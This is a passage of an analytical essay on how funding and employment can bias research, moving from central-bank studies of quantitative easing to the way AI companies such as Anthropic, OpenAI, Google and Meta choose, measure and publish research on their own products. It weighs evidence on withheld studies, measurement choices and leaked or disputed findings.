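They also traced the authors' later careers on a six-step scale of job ranks. Central-bank economists who had reported larger effects on output tended to advance further. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a gain of roughly half a rank, or half the step from Economist to Senior Economist.

Managers had many opportunities to influence the research. Fabo and colleagues surveyed heads of research at 24 central banks, which together employed more than 750 research economists. Half said managers sometimes assigned topics directly, and another 21% said they often did. Managers always reviewed papers before release at 38% of the banks and often did at another 21%. At a third of the banks, papers at least sometimes needed the board's approval.

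Germany's Bundesbank seems to be an exception. Its leaders openly criticized quantitative easing, and papers with Bundesbank co-authors found it less effective at raising output than academic papers did. Fabo and colleagues acknowledged that the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. If the difference holds up, it suggests that findings follow what the institution's leaders believe, even where nobody makes a profit.

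In *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, Weale and Wieladek (2023) challenged the main result by pointing out that a few papers with very large estimates could distort an ordinary regression. For purchases worth 1% of national income, that method put the gap in the peak effect on output at 0.16 percentage points, which is large beside an average estimate of 0.24%. The gap fell to 0.06 with a method based on the median, and to 0.02 with a technique designed to resist several kinds of extreme values. Neither of the smaller figures was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the same was true in most of their other tests, though the findings about language and careers still held.

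Weale and Wieladek had a stake in the matter, since they disclosed that both had worked at the Bank of England and written papers in the sample. Their criticism is still serious. Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) replied to it in *Fifty Shades of QE: Robust Evidence*, whose subtitle suggests that they stood by their findings.

The dispute is partly about how to treat papers with extreme results. Weale and Wieladek themselves say that the large outliers all came from papers with a fairly high share of central-bank authors. Perhaps most central-bank economists reported much the same effects as academics, while a few reported far larger ones. That would still skew the average result a policymaker sees, but it would not support the claim that employment biases everyone's findings. The link with promotion matters more for the third premise, and the critics agree on it.

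Fabo and colleagues also offered a more innocent explanation. People who believe in government intervention may choose to work at central banks, while sceptics stay in universities, and each group may favour evidence that fits its existing views. The European Central Bank published this study of central bankers' bias in its own working paper series, which counts against the strongest form of the argument.

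### How honest researchers can bias a field

The innocent explanation for the central banks resembles industrial selection, in which a company finds researchers whose methods or opinions already suit it and funds them without interfering in their work.

Suppose ten university groups study whether chatbots weaken students' writing, and the harm takes a year to appear. Five groups test students after two weeks, and five follow students for two years. At first each group publishes one paper a year, so half of the papers find harm. Then a chatbot company funds the five groups that use the short test, and each of them can now publish four papers a year while the others still publish one. Now 20 of the 25 papers each year find no harm, although nobody has changed a method or hidden a result.

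The effect can grow over time. The funded groups train more students, who learn the two-week test and have more publications when they apply for jobs. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop between funding, publishing and promotion. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner built a formal model of the process, in which a company misleads a whole community of scientists without corrupting any of them. The company needs only a field in which researchers use different methods, and a way to tell which methods tend to favour its product.

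The counterfactual test does not detect industrial selection. Each of the five funded groups would have published its study in the same way if the result had hurt the company, so each passes the test, but the literature as a whole is still misleading. Protecting individual researchers from pressure would not fix this, because nobody pressured them.

An employer can select people in the same way by hiring them. Carlsmith wrote that he felt better about joining Anthropic than about joining some of its competitors because its values were closer to his own. He had formed his main views on AI before he arrived, so the company did not have to change his mind, and he expected to remain more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person there. People who think that Anthropic does more harm than good mostly don't apply, and some who come to think so leave, as Coxon did. A team built this way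 may have many honest disagreements and still include few people who start out suspecting that the product is bad for people.

Some evidence suggests that industry funding makes AI research more visible. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. In the last five of those years, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another. The difference may partly reflect better equipment or better researchers, and most of the papers are about technology and contain little about its social effects. The findings show that industry funding is associated with more attention, as industrial selection requires, but they do not show that it has distorted any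 conclusion.

### What carries over to AI companies

Anthropic's researchers work under conditions more like those of central-bank economists than those of doctors who run drug trials. They are employees studying their own institution, they need its approval to publish, and many of them presumably joined because they believed in its work. The evidence on careers at central banks is therefore a reasonable ground for concern, even without a comparable record of promotions at an AI company.

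The Bundesbank result suggests an unfamiliar kind of bias, in which researchers' findings drift towards what their leaders believe. Anthropic's leaders believe that AI will be enormously powerful and possibly disastrous. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If Anthropic's research has this bias, it would tend to show large effects, both good and bad. The result to watch for would be that Claude makes little difference.

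The figure of 1.27 from the drug trials cannot be applied to Anthropic. A drug trial usually compares a treatment with a named alternative and counts fixed outcomes, such as heart attacks. Someone studying how Claude affects people's thinking has to decide what good thinking is and how to recognise it in a conversation. Those decisions create more opportunities for design bias, which could make the effect larger. But a single trial can determine whether a drug reaches the market, while one study of Claude's users will rarely determine anything so important, so the effect could also be smaller.

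Like Oostrom's test for drugs, a direct test for AI would pair a company's study with an outside study of the same effect of the same model and compare their results. But outsiders rarely have the records they would need.

The closest example in Bak-Coleman and colleagues' survey is a study by X, then called Twitter, of whether fact-checking notes written by users reduced the spread of misleading posts. The company measured engagement after a note appeared and found a meaningful drop, but most of the sharing had already happened by then. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that including the earlier sharing would have led to a very different conclusion, and later research found that delays made the notes substantially less effective. The company's figures could be accurate even if it chose to measure what suited it best.

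Even with enough pairs of studies, outsiders with no stake of their own would be hard to find. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier research in which 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. Comparing company researchers with these authors could make the sponsorship effect look smaller than it is. Fabo and colleagues point out that academics without such ties are under pressure to publish striking results. A striking result about AI may well be an alarming one, so a gap between company and university findings could reflect bias in either group.

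## Choosing the questions and the measures

Members of Anthropic's societal-impacts team say they mostly choose their own projects. Field reported that managers rarely assign projects and that the researchers often decide what to study next based on what they notice in the data. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, once messaged Ganguli to suggest studying the economic effects of AI, without realising that the team was already discussing how to do it. That project became the Anthropic Economic Index.

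The episode suggests that the researchers have a good deal of freedom from day to day to choose what they study. But it is a weak test of that freedom, because Amodei and the team wanted the same study. A project he disliked would be more informative.

Most of the team told Field that they lack the time and resources for all their ideas. A small team in that position drops many ideas anyway, so an awkward project can disappear without anyone forbidding it. Requests from colleagues also take up the team's time. For work on election misuse, the researchers built tests and ran regular analyses for the safety team, which used the results to set its priorities. Ganguli also meets the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, every month, and they often discuss how the research could do more to improve Claude. Several groups inside Anthropic can therefore use research on where Claude gives bad advice,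 but it is harder to think of one that needs to know whether some customers would be better off without Claude.

### What companies publish about

One way to look for gaps in a research agenda is to count published papers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 study from the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council in the United States, Strauss, Moure and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers divided credit for each paper according to its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. They then searched titles and abstracts for words associated with risks in real use.

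Papers on these risks made up 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. The table shows four of the eight areas, with each count as a share of that group's papers.

| Area | Company papers | Share | University papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Influence on behaviour | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |

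The companies gave accuracy about twice the share that universities did. This makes commercial sense, since a chatbot that invents facts loses customers. Universities gave misinformation and medical settings more than twice the companies' share. But the two groups gave the same tiny share to influence on behaviour, and Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Universities have the same gap as the companies, so commercial interest can't fully explain it. Strauss and colleagues think outsiders lack the data for such research. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the companies, which have the data, published so little.

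This is weak evidence about Anthropic. Of the 1,527 company papers, Google DeepMind accounted for 969 and Anthropic for 62. The keywords are also crude. A paper on loneliness among chatbot users would count as behavioural only if its title or abstract used a word such as "addictive" or "persuasive", while a paper on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training, would count automatically. The data end in March 2025, and Ganguli still described his team's research on emotional uses of Claude as relatively new that December. Most importantly, a count of publications can't show whether a topic went unstudied or a company studied it without publishing the results.

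Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps to commercial pressure and to concern about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. The peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), repeats this explanation. The concern about existential risk fits the worry that research drifts towards what an institution's leaders believe. Leaders who expect future models to be catastrophic may well assign most of their researchers to that problem and few to what chatbots do to people now, without thinking about sales.

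### Thresholds

Once researchers have a question, their choices of measure, sample, duration and statistical threshold can still bias the answer. This design bias can occur without any dishonesty. The Facebook experiment from the 2020 US election shows how much a study's conclusion can depend on its statistical threshold.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users for *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. They ran the same experiment with 15,585 Instagram users. Afterwards, they scored each person 1 for a reported Trump vote, −1 for a Biden vote and 0 for anything else. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026. Allcott and colleagues equate this to 2.6% of Trump voters staying at home,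 or 1.3% switching to Biden.

The result had a p-value of 0.015. If leaving Facebook had no effect on votes, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 15 of every 1,000 such experiments. Researchers usually call an effect significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so they would have called this one significant if it had been the study's only outcome.

But the researchers tested eight main outcomes on each of two platforms. Even if neither platform affected anything, 16 independent tests at the 0.05 level would more likely than not produce at least one false alarm. Allcott and colleagues therefore used q-values, which adjust for the number of tests. The Trump result had a q-value of 0.076. If researchers accept every result with a q-value at or below that, they should expect up to about 7.6% of the accepted results to be false alarms. The limit in their plan was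 5%, so the Trump result narrowly missed it.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers had used a looser rule than this one when measuring benefits to wellbeing. The table compares the two rules.

| Effect of leaving Facebook | p | q | Counts if p is below 0.1 | Counts if q is below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less political participation | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
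| Fewer net votes for Trump | 0.015 | 0.076 | Yes | No |
| Less hostility towards the other party | 0.049 | 0.189 | Yes | No |
| Less political knowledge | 0.069 | 0.190 | Yes | No |

The looser rule would have supported one claim that hurt Meta, that Facebook makes people more hostile to the other party, and one that helped it, that Facebook makes people better informed. The stricter rule supported neither. Allcott and colleagues had also registered the stricter rule on 22 September 2020, the day before Meta began deactivating accounts, and they applied it to every test.

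The charge of bias therefore rests on comparing this experiment with the wellbeing study, which Meta's researchers published in 2010. The two have different authors and different numbers of tests, and a single pair of studies cannot show that anyone chose thresholds to suit the company. Still, a reader who learns only that an effect was "not significant" misses useful information. Allcott and colleagues did mention the possible effect on Trump votes in their abstract, and Nieman Lab put it in the headline of *People who got off Facebook for 6 pivotal weeks in 2020* (2024).

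### Duration, endpoints and blame

A short experiment can miss harm that develops slowly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that many studies of social media ask people to take a break, because adults who have never used it are hard to find. If years of use have made someone depressed or extreme, a few weeks away may not reverse the damage, and the people around them who still use the platform can continue to expose them to its effects. Allcott and colleagues gave similar warnings about their own experiment, which effectively measured five weeks of absence because both groups spent the first week offline.

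A short experiment in which people stop using a product favours a company whose product does slow damage, though it can still detect harm. Allcott and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which leaving Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections reduced political polarisation. But paying people to stop using Claude for a month would reveal little about whether two years of use had weakened their writing, since a month may be too short to recover a lost skill.

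The choice of which outcome to measure also affects research on AI and productivity, as it did Twitter's study of fact-checking notes. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated on average that Claude made them 50% more productive. Most of the gain came from producing more, and the time savings were smaller. Some people spent considerably more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug or clean up its code. Measuring only output would therefore have shown a large benefit, while measuring only hours worked would have shown a more modest one.

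Anthropic reported both measures and warned that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up. This is good practice, but the headline figure is still an estimate by people who make the product.

Researchers can also shift attention from the product to the people who use it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fossil fuel companies sponsoring work on personal carbon footprints. They cite a study in which Facebook's researchers argued that users were more responsible than the algorithm for polarisation. They also cite more recent industry research that attributed some of social media's harm to people's negative beliefs about it. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on labels that discourage users from sharing bad content. Such labels may work, but research on them doesn't examine the design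 of the feed. Independent researchers also came to focus on users, because the companies gave them data on what users did and almost none on how the algorithms worked.

Usage data from chatbots could encourage the same habit. Researchers can easily use a million conversations to find out what people ask Claude to do, but the answer describes users, whereas studying how Claude's manner changes what they ask for next would examine the product. Anthropic's team has asked questions about the product too. Durmus worked on a paper about the value judgements Claude expresses, and McCain, who built Anthropic Insights, works on limiting sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter and agree.

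### What conversations leave out

Most of a conversation's consequences come after it ends. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that Anthropic Insights doesn't show what people do afterwards, and McCain told Field that researchers are "left to sort of guess what the actual impact on society will be". Suppose a student asks Claude to explain a proof, thanks it and hands in the homework. The record shows a satisfied user, but not whether the student fails an exam two months later or goes on to a career in mathematics because the explanation was good.

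This limit probably favours the company. It hides good consequences as well as bad ones, but many of the benefits people want from a chatbot, such as working code or a finished letter, appear in the conversation itself, while dependence and lost skills take longer to develop.

Interviews, such as those Anthropic held with almost 81,000 people, can reveal more about how Claude affects its users. But people may not notice slow changes in themselves, and users who quit because Claude harmed them were presumably less likely to take part.

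The privacy rules also tend to favour the company, although that isn't their purpose. Because the tool drops small clusters, published studies cannot show rare harms, however severe. Tamkin and colleagues gave the example of a single case of extreme misuse. After a privacy audit in 2026, Anthropic said it planned to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster, which will protect users better but also hide more rare events.

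Anthropic can see more than it publishes. When its staff use the tool to enforce the company's rules, they switch off the minimum sizes, and a few authorised people can trace results to particular accounts. Anthropic may therefore know about rare harms that cannot appear in its published studies of usage. A published study that finds no sign of a problem doesn't establish much either, since Tamkin and colleagues say that the tool cannot prove a pattern is absent.

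The original study covered individual subscribers and users of the free version, but left out businesses and anyone who reached Claude through the application programming interface (API), which lets customers build the model into their own software. Tamkin and colleagues explained that they were studying individual use. Strauss and colleagues criticised the omission, and in September 2025 the team published its first analysis of business use through the API. The three studies that outside groups designed in 2026 again excluded business and API customers.

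This exclusion favours the company in research on jobs. A firm that replaced its call centre with Claude would probably do so through the API, so a study of individual accounts would miss some of the most direct evidence of lost work. It would also miss job applicants who never use Claude themselves but whose applications an employer sorts with it. The exclusion matters much less for research on companionship or personal advice, which people mostly seek from their own accounts.

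### Where the method exaggerates problems

Other limits count against Anthropic. Claude answers each of the researcher's questions for every conversation, even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. Anthropic's guidance for researchers illustrates this with a deliberately silly question about each user's attitude to running. Claude might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity.

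The same thing happens with questions about harm. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation and provides no way to answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. Even if Claude behaved well in 950 of 1,000 conversations, the output would place all 1,000 in clusters that describe problems, and a careless reader might conclude that Claude always fails. Anthropic advises researchers to offer an answer such as "nothing notable", or to first select the relevant conversations with a separate filter.

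The wording of the results can add to the exaggeration. The tool's instructions to Claude include the statement that "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred", because Anthropic also uses the tool to find misuse and would rather have some false alarms than miss a real case. Claude also tends to name a problem when asked to look for one. As a result, it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". A cluster's label often reflects its most worrying members, so most of its conversations may be milder than the label suggests.

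Anthropic strongly advises against using open-ended clusters to estimate how common a harm such as sycophancy is. The advice is technically sound, but it also conveniently gives the company a ready answer to any unflattering result. In fairness, the same caution should apply to favorable findings, such as a claim that satisfaction is common.

Researchers can reduce these errors by rewording their questions. Anthropic's own staff have an advantage here because they revise a question many times over several weeks until it works. Outside groups couldn't do this with Claude conversations because every attempt would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had to settle them before seeing any results from Claude. Some questions that had worked well on WildChat worked poorly on Claude conversations, which include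 less casual and creative writing. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters.

Repeated revision makes a measure more accurate, but it also creates an opportunity for design bias. A researcher who sees the results after each attempt may keep rewording a question that makes Claude look bad and stop once the answer seems reasonable. Someone who works at Anthropic may consider a slightly more favorable answer reasonable than an outsider would. The outside groups had worse questions but less opportunity to introduce this bias. Staff could keep most of the accuracy and remove most of the opportunity for bias by revising a question on one sample of conversations, finalizing the wording, and then running it once on a new sample.

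### Claude as the judge of Claude

The direction of any bias is harder to determine when Claude evaluates its own behaviour. A model that doesn't recognise flattery when writing it may also miss it when reading, which would favour the company. But Claude tends to find fault when asked, which biases the results against the company. Nobody can say which effect is larger unless people read a sample of the conversations.

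The published accuracy figures don't settle this, because they cover only the topics of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew in advance. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That gives reason to trust a claim such as "over 10% of conversations are about building websites and apps". But Anthropic says that researchers should not cite the test in support of Claude's judgements about a user's emotions or a model's behaviour, and questions about wellbeing and dependence usually need those judgements.

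Researchers can check Claude's answers when the software keeps a separate record. In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the company compared Claude's labels with automatic records of each session. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show changes to code. Flattery leaves no such record, so the nearest equivalent would be to ask volunteers to share their conversations, have people judge them without seeing Claude's answers, and publish how often those judgments match Claude's.

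Several other errors don't bias the results in an obvious direction. Two runs on the same conversations will sort them into different clusters, so a small difference in size between clusters may mean nothing. The tool puts each conversation in only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on its main site cover several topics. Findings about Claude's users may not apply to users of ChatGPT or Gemini.

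### What insiders know to ask

The best defence of letting insiders choose the questions is that they notice things outsiders wouldn't know to look for. When Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, it said the group would have "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". In the spam network that the team found, for example, no individual conversation broke the company's rules, and the abuse became visible only when the tool grouped similar requests from many accounts. An outsider reading a few hundred of those conversations would probably have seen nothing wrong.

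Anthropic's study of its own workforce combined a survey with interviews of 53 employees and internal records of how they used Claude Code. Some employees worried about losing the skills needed to check Claude's work, and some said that junior colleagues asked them questions less often. One expected AI eventually to "make me and many others irrelevant". More than half said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. A university could have surveyed programmers elsewhere, but it could not have combined interviews with internal records from people who get new models early. However, these employees were answering questions from their own employer.

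Searching for patterns without a fixed hypothesis gives a developer's own researchers less control over the answer, because they may find something nobody expected. But they still choose what to ask about each conversation and which of several thousand clusters to describe in the paper. In their first study, Tamkin and colleagues picked out dream interpretation, fantasy role-playing games and traffic management as particularly interesting examples of how people used Claude.

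Anthropic wrote that the outside groups in its 2026 trial "pursued research we would not have thought to design ourselves". One group, from Stanford, asked how often people give Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves, but the group found it in more than half of the conversations. That figure relied on Claude's judgements, so the group was less independent in measuring the answer than in choosing the question.

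## Deciding what gets published

Resignations, leaks and lawsuits have exposed disputes at OpenAI, Google and Meta over which studies to publish. Anthropic, by comparison, has published several findings that make its product look bad.

### Who can stop a paper

Several departments normally have a say in whether a paper is published. Lawyers look for trade secrets, personal data and sentences that might help someone sue the company. Communications staff consider how newspapers will report the result, and policy staff how legislators will use it. A product manager may object to how the paper describes the product. An executive settles any disagreement among them.

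Most reviewers have a good reason to be involved. A paper that revealed customers' conversations, for example, ought to be delayed. But each reviewer is accountable for the damage a paper might do to the company, and hardly anyone is accountable for the damage done by withholding it. Suppose five reviewers each approve nine out of ten unfavourable papers, and each decides independently. All five would approve only about 59% of those papers (0.9^5), so the company would stop about four in ten even though no single reviewer was especially strict. Real reviewers tend to object to the same papers, so the company would probably stop fewer.

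Edits are even harder for outsiders to detect than refusals to publish. A reviewer can ask the authors to move a result from the summary to an appendix, or to replace "harm" with "mixed effects". The paper still appears, and nobody outside the company can compare it with the draft.

### OpenAI

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on how AI could damage the economy. According to Futurism, WIRED's four sources said that at least two members of the economic research team had quit over the matter.

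One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 and later joined METR. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), he told colleagues in a farewell message that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. WIRED learned of the message from sources.

After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff on Slack that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he argued that OpenAI was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", and that people therefore expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes. That is reasonable to ask of a company but awkward to ask of its researchers, because an economist may be able to show that ChatGPT reduces the hiring of junior copywriters without knowing what to do about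 it.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024, and that the team studied disruptions as well as benefits. Both sides could be right, because a larger team can publish more papers and still withhold the worst findings.

An older complaint is the best sourced, because Miles Brundage made it under his own name. Brundage, who led an OpenAI team that worked on preparing for highly advanced AI, resigned in October 2024 and wrote publicly that the company had become so prominent that it was "hard for me to publish" on everything he considered important. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, recalled an earlier episode in which chief executive Sam Altman berated a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a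 paper that implicitly criticised the company. OpenAI employees would have noticed the rebuke, even though Toner was not one of them.

When Brundage left, the economists on his team moved to Chatterji. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who made his name in political damage control. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted Lehane's view that OpenAI's job was to explain to people why AI is "going to be really good". Economists working under Lehane can still do honest work, but his purpose is different from theirs.

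The most specific allegations came later that month, when Jasmine Sun wrote about Lehane in The New York Times. According to Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, Sun's sources said Lehane had killed or sidelined five research projects. The projects concerned AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, differences between urban and rural use, how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts.

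Sun's sources for this were anonymous, but Lehane spoke on the record and did not deny that OpenAI had given some kinds of research less priority. "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics," he told her. That is a fair objection to long-run forecasts about a technology only a few years old, as Saunders concedes. It hardly applies to the other four, since counting how many women use ChatGPT or measuring how much electricity it consumes is clearly applied research.

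The same sources described a rule that OpenAI would not release anything about a problem "until we have a solution for it". Such a rule leads to selective publication even if everyone follows it in good faith. A study showing that ChatGPT saves time can be published at once because it needs no solution, while one showing lost jobs has to wait for a policy that may take years to devise. Meanwhile, the people who might devise that policy don't know about the problem.

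OpenAI has continued to publish on the economy. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) presents a framework covering 921 occupations and 148 million US jobs, and appears on the company's website under "Global Affairs", the name of Lehane's department. The economists put 18% of jobs at relatively higher risk of disappearing in the near term. Morningstar reported this as "just 18%" and as a rebuttal to gloomier forecasts, but 18% of 148 million is about 27 million jobs, so the same result could have supported a much more alarming headline.

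In August 2026 OpenAI released a 69-page report on how businesses use ChatGPT. *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* (Forlini, 2026) drew attention to a small table in the report. The table shows no statistically significant link between a company's revenue per employee and how heavily its staff use AI, once the researchers account for other differences between companies.

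This is less damaging than it sounds, because the revenue figures date from before the employees began using ChatGPT and so cannot show whether the product makes companies richer. Customers would care far more about how revenue changed after employees started using it, which the report does not cover. Forlini also noticed a footnote disclosing that OpenAI had paid the two academics among the five authors as contractors. She wondered whether the researchers had found more than they published, and concluded that the public would never know.

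OpenAI has also published uncomfortable research on wellbeing. According to The New York Times, its safety researchers worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to survey more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and run a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. They reported in March 2025 that the heaviest users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, although lonely people may use it more. Because this research came from safety researchers and an outside partner, it is only weak evidence of how OpenAI treats its economists.

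Some of what the public wants to know isn't in OpenAI's records. Pamela Mishkin, who led the economic research team for a time and left in May 2026, had pushed the company to share more data on how people use ChatGPT. But she told Tiku (*Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, 2026) that such data would not show whether an AI agent was about to replace an outsourced worker.

### Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics research team. In 2020 she and several co-authors, including two at the University of Washington, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, including the energy used to train them, the prejudices they absorb from internet text, and people's tendency to see understanding in fluent sentences. Google already used such models in its search engine.

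A manager asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She asked who had objected and on what grounds, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not tell her. In December, Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, gave staff two reasons for the decision about the paper. He said the authors had submitted it for internal review only a day before the conference's deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. These would be ordinary reasons to ask for a revision, but they do not clearly explain why the paper had to be withdrawn or why Gebru could not learn who had raised the objections. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and its authors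 in Washington did not need Google's permission to publish. It appeared in March 2021.

Three weeks after Gebru's departure, Reuters reported in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) that the company had introduced a "sensitive topics" review that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing certain subjects, such as analysing faces or sorting people by race, gender or politics. HR Career's *Google baulks at research terms* lists others, including the oil industry, China, COVID-19 and bias in Google's own services. Reviewing the last of these gave public relations staff a say in whether Google's scientists looked for faults in its products.

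The new procedure added to an existing review that checked papers for problems such as leaked trade secrets, but it did not prevent last-minute interference. Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters that a senior manager reviewed a study of content recommendation shortly before publication and told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The authors then removed every reference to Google's products, according to VOA Learning English.

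Reuters found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. Reuters relied on internal messages as well as interviews, so this evidence is stronger than the anonymous accounts from OpenAI. Google declined to comment. Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethics team with Gebru, warned of "a serious problem of censorship" if Google blocked papers for reasons unrelated to their quality. Google dismissed her two months later, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

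Google's more recent limits seem to have more to do with competition. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former scientists at Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that stricter vetting had made it harder to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that "strategic" papers on generative AI now wait six months, and that researchers often have to persuade several staff members that a paper deserves publication.

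Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind reportedly also held back work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so protecting Google's image doesn't fully explain the policy. Perhaps it wanted to avoid a dispute in which the two companies published each other's faults, though that would have benefited users of both companies' products.

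### Meta

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal revealed the contents of documents that Frances Haugen had taken from Facebook (now Meta). On one slide, the company's researchers had written, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." They had shown such results to colleagues, but the company had not published them.

Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had problems with body image, not all teenage girls. It also pointed out that on 11 of the 12 issues the researchers asked about, more of the struggling girls thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. Both corrections matter, and the girls' own opinions about what caused their troubles are weak evidence of cause. But Meta offered this context, and released some of the slides, only after the leak forced it to respond. Outside researchers could have raised the same points two years earlier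 if they had seen the work.

In 2025, Meta staff alleged to Congress that lawyers had discouraged research on children in virtual reality and that the company had deleted evidence of harm. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, made similar claims at a Senate hearing that September. Meta called the allegations a false narrative that critics had built from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality, including youth safety, since the start of 2022. That figure would be more useful alongside the number of studies Meta refused. The staff's account is also consistent with a company worried that its research could be used against it in a lawsuit.

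The third case is a 2020 experiment, code-named Project Mercury, in which Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. US school districts suing Meta obtained documents about the study and described them in court filings that became public in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. Meta stopped the project and did not publish the result.

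The districts allege that Meta buried the study because it disliked the result, then lied to Congress about what it knew. A Meta spokesman replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). In a fuller defence, which LegalReader reproduced, he said the study was a pilot to see whether the researchers could overcome "expectation effects", and that they could not.

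Someone who believes that Facebook makes people miserable may report feeling better after quitting even if quitting did nothing, and no experiment can hide from people whether they have quit. Fast Company reported that some Meta staff nevertheless rejected this explanation. TechSpot reported that internal discussions had compared the company's conduct to the tobacco industry's.

A similar experiment from the same year weakens Meta's defence. Allcott, Gentzkow and their colleagues asked participants in their 2020 election study about their mood as well as their politics. In 2025 they reported that people who left Facebook for the six weeks before the election improved by 0.06 standard deviations on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety. These participants knew they had quit, just as those in Project Mercury did, but the researchers still published the result. The effect was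 small, so the result Meta withheld may also have been less dramatic than "causal evidence of harm" suggests.

The table separates what is reasonably well established in each dispute from what people allege.

| Dispute | Established | Alleged | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's economists | Cunningham left; Brundage publicly blamed publishing limits for part of his decision | Managers avoided negative findings; Lehane dropped five projects | It has expanded economic research; it prefers applied work |
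| Google, Gebru's paper | A manager asked her to withdraw it or remove names | Google fired her for refusing | The paper fell short, and she resigned |
| Google, sensitive topics | Internal pages describe the review; messages ask for a positive tone | The review amounts to censorship | Declined to comment |
| Meta, Haugen's documents | Researchers reported harm to some teenagers; Meta kept the work internal | Meta hid what it knew | The press misread the results |
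| Meta, virtual reality | Former researchers testified to Congress | Lawyers blocked research; managers had evidence deleted | It approved nearly 180 studies; any deletions protected privacy |
| Meta, Project Mercury | Meta ran the study, stopped it and did not publish | It stopped because of the result | The pilot's method failed |

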